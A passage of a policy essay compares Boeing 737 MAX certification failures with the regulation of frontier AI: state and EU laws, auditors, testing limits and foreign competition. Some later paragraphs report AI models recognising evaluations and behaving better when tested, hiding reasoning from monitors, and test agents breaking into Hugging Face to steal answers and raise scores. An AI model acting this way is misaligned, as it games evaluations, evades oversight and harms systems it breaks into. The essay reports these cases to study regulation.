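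The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without the pilots doing anything. It relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

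Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to need just a short computer course and no simulator training to fly the MAX, which would make the plane cheaper for airlines to adopt. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million with this customer alone, or at least $391 million if Southwest exercised every option.

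The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that this goal shaped the design. In 2013 an engineer proposed a system, already used on another Boeing plane, that would give pilots a second, calculated reading of their speed. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might lead to simulator training. That June, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the employees who acted for the FAA also agreed.

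Managers also tracked the schedule with a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 they cut 2,000 hours from one set of electronics tests to save money.

### What the regulator did not know

In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. An internal Boeing survey that month found that 39% of the responding employees who acted for the FAA had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The FAA certified the first model of the MAX on March 8, 2017.

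Some of them knew about problems with MCAS and did not tell the agency. The table lists the main gaps the House committee found.

| Date | What people at Boeing knew or did | What the FAA knew |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to unintended MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed four seconds. | The committee found no evidence that Boeing shared this, though at least four employees acting for the FAA knew. |
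| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. | The officials who agreed to the removal did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. |
| June 2016 | An employee acting for the FAA raised concerns about false sensor readings after a test flight. | The employee did not pass the concerns on. |
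| August 2017 | Boeing found that a warning meant to show when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX planes. It planned to fix this in 2020. | Boeing told the FAA after the first crash. |

The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with its request to remove MCAS from the manual.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air plane in Indonesia caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots, who did not know the system existed, could not save the plane, and all 189 people on board died. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause another 15 fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the life of the fleet. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and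 Canada grounded the plane before the FAA did.

An FAA review drafted between the two crashes found that Boeing had complied with the agency's regulations when it certified MCAS. The House committee saw this as evidence that the regulations themselves were seriously flawed. Its report also blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA and described cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, so its authorship is partisan, but the most damaging facts in it come from Boeing's own emails and presentations.

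### How companies can compete inside a common rule

Airbus also had to certify the A320neo, under European rules similar to the American ones, and each regulator accepted much of the other's work. Neither company could save time by skipping certification, and Boeing instead competed over choices that the rules left open.

Boeing could update a design first certified in 1967 and meet some older requirements instead of current ones. For example, the FAA let it leave out of the 737 MAX a central display that tells pilots about faults and ranks them by urgency. Most new designs since 1982 have had one, but Boeing argued that installing it would be impractical and expensive. Boeing could also choose how to describe MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, and it did not have to tell anyone about the test pilot's slow reaction. These choices affected how closely the FAA examined the plane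 and how much training pilots received.

Delegation made it easier to use this freedom badly. The Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew enough to question the design, and in 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. But they raised their doubts with colleagues who wanted to finish the plane, and the rules did not always require them to tell the regulator. An AI regulator that relied on developers' employees to test models would have the same problem, however well qualified those employees were.

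Penalties were also small compared with what Boeing stood to gain. Under a 2015 settlement over earlier compliance problems, the FAA could demand up to $24 million more if Boeing broke its promises. The Southwest discount alone was worth at least eight times as much.

The crashes cost Boeing far more, nearly $19 billion by January 2020. But as at the Davis-Besse reactor, such a loss deters only managers who think it reasonably likely. Suppose avoiding simulator training saved Boeing $200 million to $391 million, and the only downside was a chance of losing $19 billion. A manager who put that chance below about 1 to 2% would think the saving worthwhile, and this calculation would leave out most of the harm to passengers.

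Competition does not explain everything that went wrong. The chief project engineer approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. Connecting MCAS to the plane's existing second sensor would surely have cost less than the crashes, so the single-sensor design looks more like a mistake than a calculated saving, though a company in less of a hurry might have caught it.

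### The 2020 reforms and the missing bolts

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which closed several of these gaps. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA may not delegate the approval of critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must also approve the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with their work face civil penalties.

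Congress soon weakened one provision of the law, which barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 unless it had a modern crew-alerting system. Boeing had not finished certifying two further versions of the MAX, and it warned that it might cancel the larger one. Days before the deadline, Congress exempted both versions in return for other safety improvements on the whole MAX fleet.

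The reforms concentrated on design, but the next failure was in manufacturing. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused emergency exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon, though nobody died. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing workers had removed the plug to repair nearby rivets and put it back without the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal. In 2025 the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and said that weak FAA enforcement had contributed.

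Boeing had received warnings about its factory years before. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that built the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that pressure to meet the schedule was damaging quality. Boeing went on to raise production, although Pierson later told the House committee that he had recommended stopping it, as the military would. He said the programme's head had replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

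After the door-plug failure, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX planes a month, a step that was unprecedented according to *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026). It was also a much stronger sanction than a fine. Moody's had estimated before the 2019 grounding that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. At that rate, nine extra planes a month would be worth about $110 million to $135 million. In September 2025 the FAA proposed to fine Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations. In one case, a Boeing employee had pressed one of the FAA's delegates to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

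The FAA's cap limited only Boeing's production and removed the company's reward for hurrying, though Boeing had so many problems in 2024 that it often built fewer planes than the cap allowed. Airbus, which was free to raise its own production, could gain from Boeing's punishment. A penalty that helps a careful rival works against a race to the bottom, in which careful companies lose business to less careful ones.

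The FAA has since relaxed the limit in stages, to 42 a month in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. Boeing plans to reach 52 in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. Slow wing production in its own factories has delayed a steady rate of 47, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. In November 2026 a new MAX production line cleared one regulatory hurdle, but it must still pass an FAA audit before it can deliver planes, according to Johnsson and Ostrower's *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (2026).

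The FAA has also begun to delegate again. In 2019 it took away Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX planes, and in September 2025 it let the company resume this work in alternate weeks. FAA inspectors do it in the other weeks, so the agency can compare the results. This seems a sensible way to use a company's staff without depending on them completely.

### Whether aviation raced to adopt AI

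Aircraft makers and airlines have also had to decide how quickly to adopt AI. In 2020 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, in which Will Hunt looked for signs that competition was making them careless. He interviewed experts from across the industry and found few signs that companies were undercutting each other on safety. Some of what they told him suggested that standards were gradually improving instead, which he called a "long, slow" race to the top.

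Companies first used AI where an error was unlikely to cause a crash, such as in predicting when parts would need maintenance and planning routes. Gupta (2020), who summarised the study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes this as a way to develop standards before applying AI to flight control. Existing certification methods encouraged this caution because they generally require engineers to trace each piece of critical software to a specific requirement. Engineers cannot do this for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from training.

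Hunt's findings are consistent with the MAX disaster, because MCAS was conventional software that followed fixed rules. The findings support the view that prior approval can stop companies from rushing a poorly understood technology into dangerous uses. But the study relied on interviews, and aviation companies may have had little to gain from letting AI fly planes in 2020, when ordinary autopilots already worked well. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their restraint was due to regulation.

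A frontier developer would also find the gradual approach difficult to copy. An airline can use AI to plan maintenance without using it to fly the aircraft, but a developer that releases a general-purpose model supplies the same system to someone writing emails and someone looking for weaknesses in a bank's software.

### Why aviation is a favourable case

A passenger on an American airline now has less than a 1 in 98 million chance of dying, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). Regulation contributed to this safety record, but so did conditions that AI developers lack or only partly share.

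A crash is impossible to hide, and investigators can usually work out its cause from the wreckage and flight recorders. Anybody who works in aviation can report a danger anonymously without fear of punishment, and analysts search these reports for problems that could cause accidents. But an AI model might give thousands of people bad advice or leave a hidden flaw in a program without anybody connecting the damage to the model.

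Aviation shows that customers have limited power to punish an unsafe manufacturer. Boeing's share price rose from $383 shortly before the Lion Air crash to $440 nine days before the Ethiopian one. Most of the company's losses came after regulators grounded the plane. Airlines had one real alternative, Airbus, which already had years of orders to fill. Catchpole and Shepardson reported that in July 2026 the head of Boeing's airliner business called its backlog "incredibly strong".

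Aircraft tests are mature. Engineers can measure how much load a wing bears before it breaks and calculate how often a pump will fail. Their weakest assumption about the 737 MAX was that pilots would recognise and correct a fault within seconds. AI evaluators have to predict how both the users and the model will behave.

Aviation regulators also have more time to review a product than AI regulators would. The FAA had more than five years between Boeing's first application for the MAX and its certification, while frontier developers release new models every few months.

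The most important difference between aviation and AI may be the size of the worst accident. Regulators made flying safe largely by learning from crashes, each of which killed at most a few hundred people. The FAA grounded the MAX only after its second crash. If AI developers are right that a future model could cause a catastrophe, an AI regulator might not have the chance to correct its rules after the first accident.

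## Whether AI rules can be written and revised fast enough

Aviation regulators had decades to correct their rules after crashes. Lawmakers writing rules for AI may have to choose between acting on guesses and waiting for a disaster to provide evidence. The technology policy scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A young technology is easy to change, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

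A common rule would be weaker if lawmakers acted early and picked the wrong risk, because every developer would spend money on work that protects nobody and could still gain an advantage by neglecting the risk that matters. It would also be weaker if lawmakers acted late, because careful developers would be at a competitive disadvantage until the rule took effect.

### From bill to binding duty

The table gives the dates of the main American state measures and of the European Union's rules for general-purpose models.

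| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Main duties apply | What it requires | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Documentation; for the most powerful models, also testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | Safety plans, a way to shut a model down, outside audits, no release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | For the worst violations, 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% |
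| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | A published safety framework that the developer must follow; incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2025 | July 2026 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million |
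| California SB 813 | February 2025 | September 2026 | State criteria due by January 2028 | Nothing from developers; the state designates expert assessors | An assessor can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | February 2025 | September 2026 | January 2029 | AI auditors must register and stay independent | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General |

SB 53 took about a year to go from introduction to taking effect. Its disclosure duties took less than six months, because its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, added them only in July 2025. But Wiener had been trying to pass an AI safety law since February 2024, when he introduced SB 1047. After vetoing that bill, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts, whose final report in June 2025 favoured a "trust, but verify" approach, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, from Wiener's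 office. Counting from SB 1047's introduction, California took 23 months to put any frontier developer under a safety law.

AB 1405 will take almost four years. A state Senate committee held the bill in August 2025, according to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. Legislators later moved the start of the register from 2027 to 2029, according to the successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

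Developers work much faster. In 2025, before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, Claude 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August, Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November. At that rate, the company would release about 19 such models between the introduction of AB 1405 and the opening of the register.

Many new models are only slightly better than the last, and lawmakers needn't respond to each one. Slow rulemaking does the most harm when a model can do something lawmakers did not plan for.

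### Early rules and late powers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The draft sorted AI systems by use, set strict duties in areas such as hiring and credit, and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators had to add those rules later.

SB 1047 targeted a more relevant risk. It covered cyberattacks that cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks in July 2026, though on a far smaller scale. However, the bill applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a cost of over $100 million. Four months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model with roughly a thirtieth of the computing operations in the bill's threshold.

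Newsom had a different objection, that the bill would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But a law based on the setting might not have covered the July break-ins either, because OpenAI was still testing the agents.

SB 53 was in force by then, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the break-ins. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists four kinds of incident that developers must report under the Illinois law, which closely follows California's. Two involve death or injury, from tampering with a model's weights or from losing control of a model. Another is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion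 of damage. The last is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Legislators had planned for disasters and deceptive models, but the first widely known incident involved break-ins during a test, which hurt nobody physically. Whether OpenAI had to report them therefore depends on how a lawyer reads the deception clause.

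The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models applied from August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that convinced Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that binding tests were needed. When the Commission wanted access to the model in May 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier could only promise that the EU would get access, if needed, "once the enforcement powers of the AI Office start in August 2026", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

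Some legislators have concluded that statutes are too slow. In September 2026, the sponsors of frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois asked developers to negotiate among themselves a framework for pacing AI, with outside verification. They explained in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI's progress was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action". They did not see the framework as a replacement for laws.

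### What Europe postponed and Congress has not passed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act. It took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before important parts of the original Act were due to apply. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendments set later deadlines, lighten requirements for some kinds of business and add some new prohibitions.

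The longest delays are for high-risk uses. Duties for systems used in areas such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in the safety components of regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The law firm Cooley explains that companies could not tell how to comply because key technical standards were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they gave the EU more time without fixing the law.

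Stanciuc wrote that OpenAI was asking Congress for something close to the system Brussels had "just agreed to thin out". That description fits the rules for high-risk uses, but the omnibus kept August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. It also made the EU's AI Office solely responsible for overseeing many products that a developer builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Frontier developers therefore got less relief from the omnibus than businesses that use AI to screen job applicants.

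As of early December 2026, the United States has no federal law that requires frontier developers to test their models, report incidents or publish safety plans. Congress has addressed narrower problems, such as sexual deepfakes in a 2025 law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for up to ten years. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary, according to Latham & Watkins.

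State officials blame Congress for leaving AI regulation to them. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar because many were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Newsom called for "robust, national regulations" when he signed California's audit laws (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which may make a federal law more likely, but any bill that the current Congress leaves unfinished will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

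### Whether the laws equalise more than disclosure

Like SB 53, the New York and Illinois laws mostly equalise disclosure requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as following the same template. Each requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but leaves them largely free to choose their precautions. The California and Illinois laws also protect employees who report dangers.

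The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that their own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous (Bores, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*). Bores, the act's sponsor, wanted it to stop companies from cutting their testing to keep up with careless rivals. The amended act has no such bar, and its maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. A company could now comply with a framework that promised much less testing than its rivals' frameworks did. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes a similar history in California, where lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law before it passed.

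In Illinois, an outside auditor will check each year whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and the developer must publish a summary. This should make it harder for a developer to quietly break its promises, but the auditor does not decide whether those promises were good enough. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which rules about releases do not cover.

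On paper, the EU also equalises safeguards between companies. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks, and the Commission can evaluate a model, restrict its sale or fine its maker (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders which argues that the most demanding duties rest in practice on what companies declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in tests.

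No frontier developer is publicly known to have paid a penalty under any of these laws. The Commission first acted in August 2026, when it sent questions to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The questions mostly concerned safety and copyright (AFP, 2026, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*). By late November it was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the AI Office was still growing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies.

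At Anthropic's August 2026 revenue rate of $65 billion a year, a $1 million state fine equals about eight minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be almost $2 billion. A large developer might still obey a state law to protect its reputation, but the state fines alone would not offset the gain from releasing an important model a month early.

### Rules that officials can update

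Legislators can reduce lag by putting a general duty in the statute and leaving the details to an agency. Bores modelled the RAISE Act on New York's data security laws, which require companies to take reasonable precautions and let the Attorney General sue those that do not. A duty like that doesn't go out of date when hackers change their methods. But it is harder to apply to a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon. Officials and courts can judge what a reasonable company would have done about a data breach because they have seen thousands of breaches, and they have little comparable evidence about such models.

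Delegating the details of a rule can also delay when it takes effect, as happened with the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems. The EU did better with general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted a code of practice in under a year, and the Commission published it in July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. Developers that sign the code can use it to show compliance, while Meta, which refused to sign, must show compliance another way.

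California was more cautious with SB 53. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether definitions such as "frontier model" need to change, but only the legislature can change them. An outdated definition could therefore stay in force for another year or two.

Giving officials more freedom to set rules also gives companies more decisions to influence. In September 2026 Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that industry practices developed alongside government oversight could keep up with AI and avoid a race to the bottom (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). They are probably right that engineers can revise a test faster than a parliament can. But an agency that can tighten a standard in three months can loosen it just as quickly, and few outsiders follow meetings about technical annexes.

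Lawmakers can also base the trigger on capability, so that a duty applies once a model can, for example, help a novice make a dangerous virus. This would cover a dangerous model that was cheap to train and exempt a large harmless one. OpenAI asked for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules in September. But a capability trigger applies later, because a developer can estimate computing power before training begins but can measure abilities only afterwards, when its staff may already be using the model. A developer also has an incentive to test half-heartedly if finding a dangerous ability brings expensive duties. Amodei's June proposal combines the two triggers, using computing power to select which models to test and the test results to determine what happens next.

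### Private assessors

Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). It would work as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show that their methods achieve this.
3. Every AI company must choose one of these regulators, pay it and follow its rules.
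4. The government checks the private regulators' results and can withdraw their licences.

Because the private regulators would compete for clients, they would have a reason to invent better and cheaper ways of checking AI systems. But a client might prefer the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to risky mortgage securities sold by the banks that paid their fees. Government checks on the regulators are supposed to prevent this, but a government agency can't check an accident rate for catastrophes that haven't happened.

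SB 813 began as something close to a regulatory market. The first version, titled "Multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (Plural Policy, *SB 813*), would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify models. If someone sued over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators replaced this with a state commission, which Thomas described while the bill was pending, and then removed the commission too (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

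Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency designates independent verification organizations, but developers don't have to hire one. A court may consider an audit as evidence but doesn't have to accept it as proof of care. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, wanted a "voluntary flexible framework", his office confirms. Without a requirement or a strong reward, a developer that pays for an assessment still bears a cost that its rivals can avoid.

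The law may matter more later. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that California was building the infrastructure for future auditing requirements. She expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed both California bills partly because national and international standards were still developing. Legislators who accept that argument would wait for standards, but auditors may have little reason to develop good ones until someone is required to buy an audit.

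Auditors' independence will also be hard to secure. SB 813 lets companies pay their assessors at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so it does little to address Karpf's worry that evaluators will hope to work for the companies they evaluate. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors in Illinois, since accountants may not understand frontier models and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience.

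### Evaluators on site and rules that expire

Embedded evaluators could shorten the first part of the lag, the time officials take to learn that something has changed. An evaluator with an employee's access might have seen Mythos Preview's hacking ability during training, months before the Commission had the legal power to demand access. But if the law lists four dangers and the evaluator finds a fifth, she can warn the government, but the developer can legally carry on. Lawmakers could let a regulator order a short pause for any serious danger, whether listed or not. This would be the fastest remedy, but it would also give officials the most discretion and companies the strongest reason to lobby them.

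Legislators can write an AI law to expire after a few years unless they renew it. This forces them to revisit outdated rules and may make them more willing to act early, because a mistake would not last. But opponents can end the law just by preventing a vote. In 2015 Congress passed a law, with a ten-year life, that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats. Despite wide support, it lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 because Congress did not renew it in time. If an AI law lapsed in the same way, a developer that had spent heavily on safety under it could face careless rivals again.

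### How much a passed test proves

Under all these designs, somebody eventually has to decide whether a model is safe enough. The tests available for that decision are weak, partly because they cover too few tasks to rule out rare failures. If a model completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar tasks. If customers gave it 100 million such tasks a day, it could still fail up to 100,000 times a day.

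Aircraft engineers calculate a new plane's risk from parts they have tested separately, because they can't fly the plane for a billion hours. Two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Nobody can do this calculation for an AI model, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates.

The statistics also depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of tests and records of real use and asked which was which. Given one of each, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Later that year, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were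 associated with recognising a test, and in some cases the model then misbehaved somewhat more often.

Newer models are also harder to supervise. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down the reasoning that evaluators check for signs of deception. In November the Commission had already asked OpenAI and Anthropic about similar reports. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to raise their score on a test by stealing the answers, which would have made the score misleading if nobody had noticed.

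Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous and a test catches eight of them. If half of those eight recognise the test and behave well, it catches only four, and the regulator approves six dangerous models instead of two. The test is still better than nothing, but an approval is much weaker evidence of safety than the public would assume.

A common rule requiring such a test would make every developer pay for it, so none would fall behind by taking it. But a developer whose model is safe would receive the same approval as one whose model passed only because it recognised the test. Research into how to tell these models apart would still cost money that a rival could save, so competition would continue to discourage it.

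A failed safety test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If evaluators watch a model help with a biological weapon or break out of its test environment, they know it can do so, even if it doesn't in other tests. It is therefore easier for regulators to justify blocking a model that fails than certifying one that passes. Before certifying a model, they would also need to weigh the developer's explanation of why it is safe, its security and its record of incidents. Companies can dispute these judgements and lobby to change them.

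## Competitors and countries the rule does not reach

Even a good test binds only the developers that a government can compel to take it. In the earlier two-firm game, a law that bound only one firm cut that firm's profit and raised its rival's. AI developers can escape a rule by being based in another country or relocating to one, by publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, or by staying below the rule's threshold.

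### How each gap brings the cost back

A foreign developer can compete for the same customers without doing the same safety work. Suppose American law requires three months of testing and a Chinese rival releases each model as soon as training ends. The rival gets three extra months of sales from every model, and some customers who switch will not come back. OpenAI (2025) warned Governor Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain if inconsistent ones slowed their competitors. OpenAI was arguing for a single national standard, but a strict national standard would give Chinese companies the same advantage.

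Regulated developers can also lose customers to open-weight models. Any cloud company can host one for little more than the cost of the computing, and a user with some skill can train it to stop refusing requests. If a regulated developer blocks certain cybersecurity requests because some come from criminals, honest security firms may move to an open model that answers all of them. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model from its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The law can still require domestic developers to test open-weight models before publishing them, but it has much less control over models published abroad or changes that users make later.

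Whether a firm gains by relocating depends on what triggers the rule. If the duties apply to anyone who sells in a country, a firm that moves its headquarters abroad must still comply to sell there. If they apply to training or internal use, the firm can do both in a data centre abroad and bring home only the finished model.

A firm can stay below a computing-power threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model gains some of the larger one's abilities with a fraction of the computing power. Only the developer of the larger model then pays for safety tests.

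### How far behind the outsiders are

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading American models by some months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted in May 2025 that China would probably match American models that year but that the United States would keep its advantage in computing power, and the second prediction has held up better.

A model can take customers without being the best, because customers also care about price. Suppose a leading model completes 80% of a customer's tasks at $10 an attempt, while an open-weight model completes 50% at $1 an attempt. Each success costs $12.50 with the leading model and $2 with the open one. A customer who can easily spot failures might well choose the open model.

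The gap in computing power is much wider than the gap between models. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios suggests that Nvidia produces roughly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026 and will produce about 100 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

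These figures leave out the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers have bought, smuggled or rented abroad. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training as long as they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

### Whether rules would use up the lead

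These numbers may mean that American developers have time to be careful. Suppose they are eight months ahead and a new law makes everyone in the United States test each model for three months. The lead falls to five months and stays there. Amodei takes this view of his own pacing plan, which he says need not eliminate the US lead.

Others think the American lead in AI offers protection, and that binding rules would shrink it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American labs had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). On that view, a rule requiring three months of testing would give Chinese developers that much more time to catch up.

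A fixed delay reduces a country's lead once, but a limit on the rate of progress keeps reducing it for as long as the limit applies. If a pace limit made American developers 20% slower than Chinese ones, an eight-month lead would shrink by 2.4 months a year and disappear in a little over three years.

Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a leading country could slow down and still finish first. If developers halve the share of computing power they use for capability research, from 50% to 25%, they finish in 22.1 months instead of 18, because their total computing power keeps growing. A country with a lead of several months could stay ahead despite that delay. In the model, the common rule that cut the risk of catastrophe most delayed the finish by 51 months, far longer than such a lead. So the United States could probably adopt a testing requirement or a mild pace limit by itself without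 losing its lead, but a long slowdown would need China to slow down too.

This assumes that Chinese developers would keep advancing at the same speed if American companies slowed down. Whether they would depends on how much they copy from those companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. If copying accounts for much of China's progress, slowing the American leaders would slow Chinese developers too, and better security would protect the American lead with fewer downsides than racing would. If Chinese developers advance mostly through their own research, every American delay narrows that lead. Nobody outside these companies can say with much confidence which is closer to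 the truth.

### Audits of foreign aviation regulators

Other industries faced foreign competitors long before AI did. In aviation, countries agreed on common minimum standards through the Chicago Convention of 1944, which now has 193 members. Each member must recognise the others' aircraft certificates and pilot licences if these meet the standards. An airline therefore doesn't need separate approval for its planes in each country it flies to, which gives governments a strong reason to join.

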